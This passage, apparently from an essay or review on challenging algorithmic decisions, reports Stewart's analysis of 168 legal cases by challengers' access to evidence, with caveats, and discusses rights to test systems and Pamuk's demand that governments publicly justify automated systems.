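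Stewart examined 168 legal and regulatory cases about algorithmic decisions from 2012 to 2025, of which 120 had ended. Challengers succeeded in 101 of the 109 completed cases where they had at least some access to evidence about the system, and in 1 of the 11 where they had none.

| Access to evidence | Succeeded | Failed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 45 | 6 | 88% |
| Partial | 56 | 2 | 97% |
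| None | 1 | 10 | 9% |

All six challenges that failed despite full access to how the algorithms worked involved online platforms, which a US law, Section 230, protected from liability. Evidence is therefore of little use to people whose claim the law does not recognize.

Stewart warns that the gap between 93% and 9% almost certainly reflects which cases reached court and does not show that access would have changed the results. The sample also includes regulators' settlements above $50,000 and their formal findings against companies, which count as successes by definition. In borderline cases, Stewart recorded partial access if the challengers could make specific, testable claims about the system, and no access if their claims were general. Specific claims are also more likely to win, so the measure of access partly reflects the strength of the case. A single researcher did all the coding,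 and the group without access contains only 11 completed cases.

Many of the successes also had little to do with individual refusals. In one, the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission won a $365,000 settlement from iTutorGroup, a tutoring company, after examining results across applicants and finding that its hiring software rejected older people. An outcome audit could have found the same pattern. Stewart has a stronger argument for interrogation rights, which is that it is unfair to deny people the chance to produce evidence, whether or not they would win.

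With such a right, CK could have submitted her own data unchanged. If the system had rated her as unable to pay, she would have had proof that the company's account of her very good credit did not describe the system that had assessed her. The test would have been convincing only on the same version of the system, so the company would have had to keep that version and a log of her data.

Organizations could reasonably object to unlimited testing. In the invented example, an applicant who saw her exact score each time could work out the whole rule from five queries, and so could a competitor. Dishonest applicants could use the tests to look for details to falsify. Stewart would let licensed representatives run the tests in high-risk fields, which should reduce both risks but make the right less convenient to use. Representatives testing a language model would also have to repeat each test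 many times, because its answers vary.

Stewart recognizes that people need evidence, somewhere to take it, a standard for judging it, and a remedy if they are right. CK had a court, a legal standard and a final judgment in her favor by 2019, but the company still told her nothing more.

A customer who worked out the agency's entire rule would still not have a justification for it. Pamuk wants governments to justify their systems as a whole, in terms the public can understand and by standards that citizens have decided through politics. If a credit agency had to do the same, it would have to defend taking 10 points from everyone in a district, and the residents could respond together.
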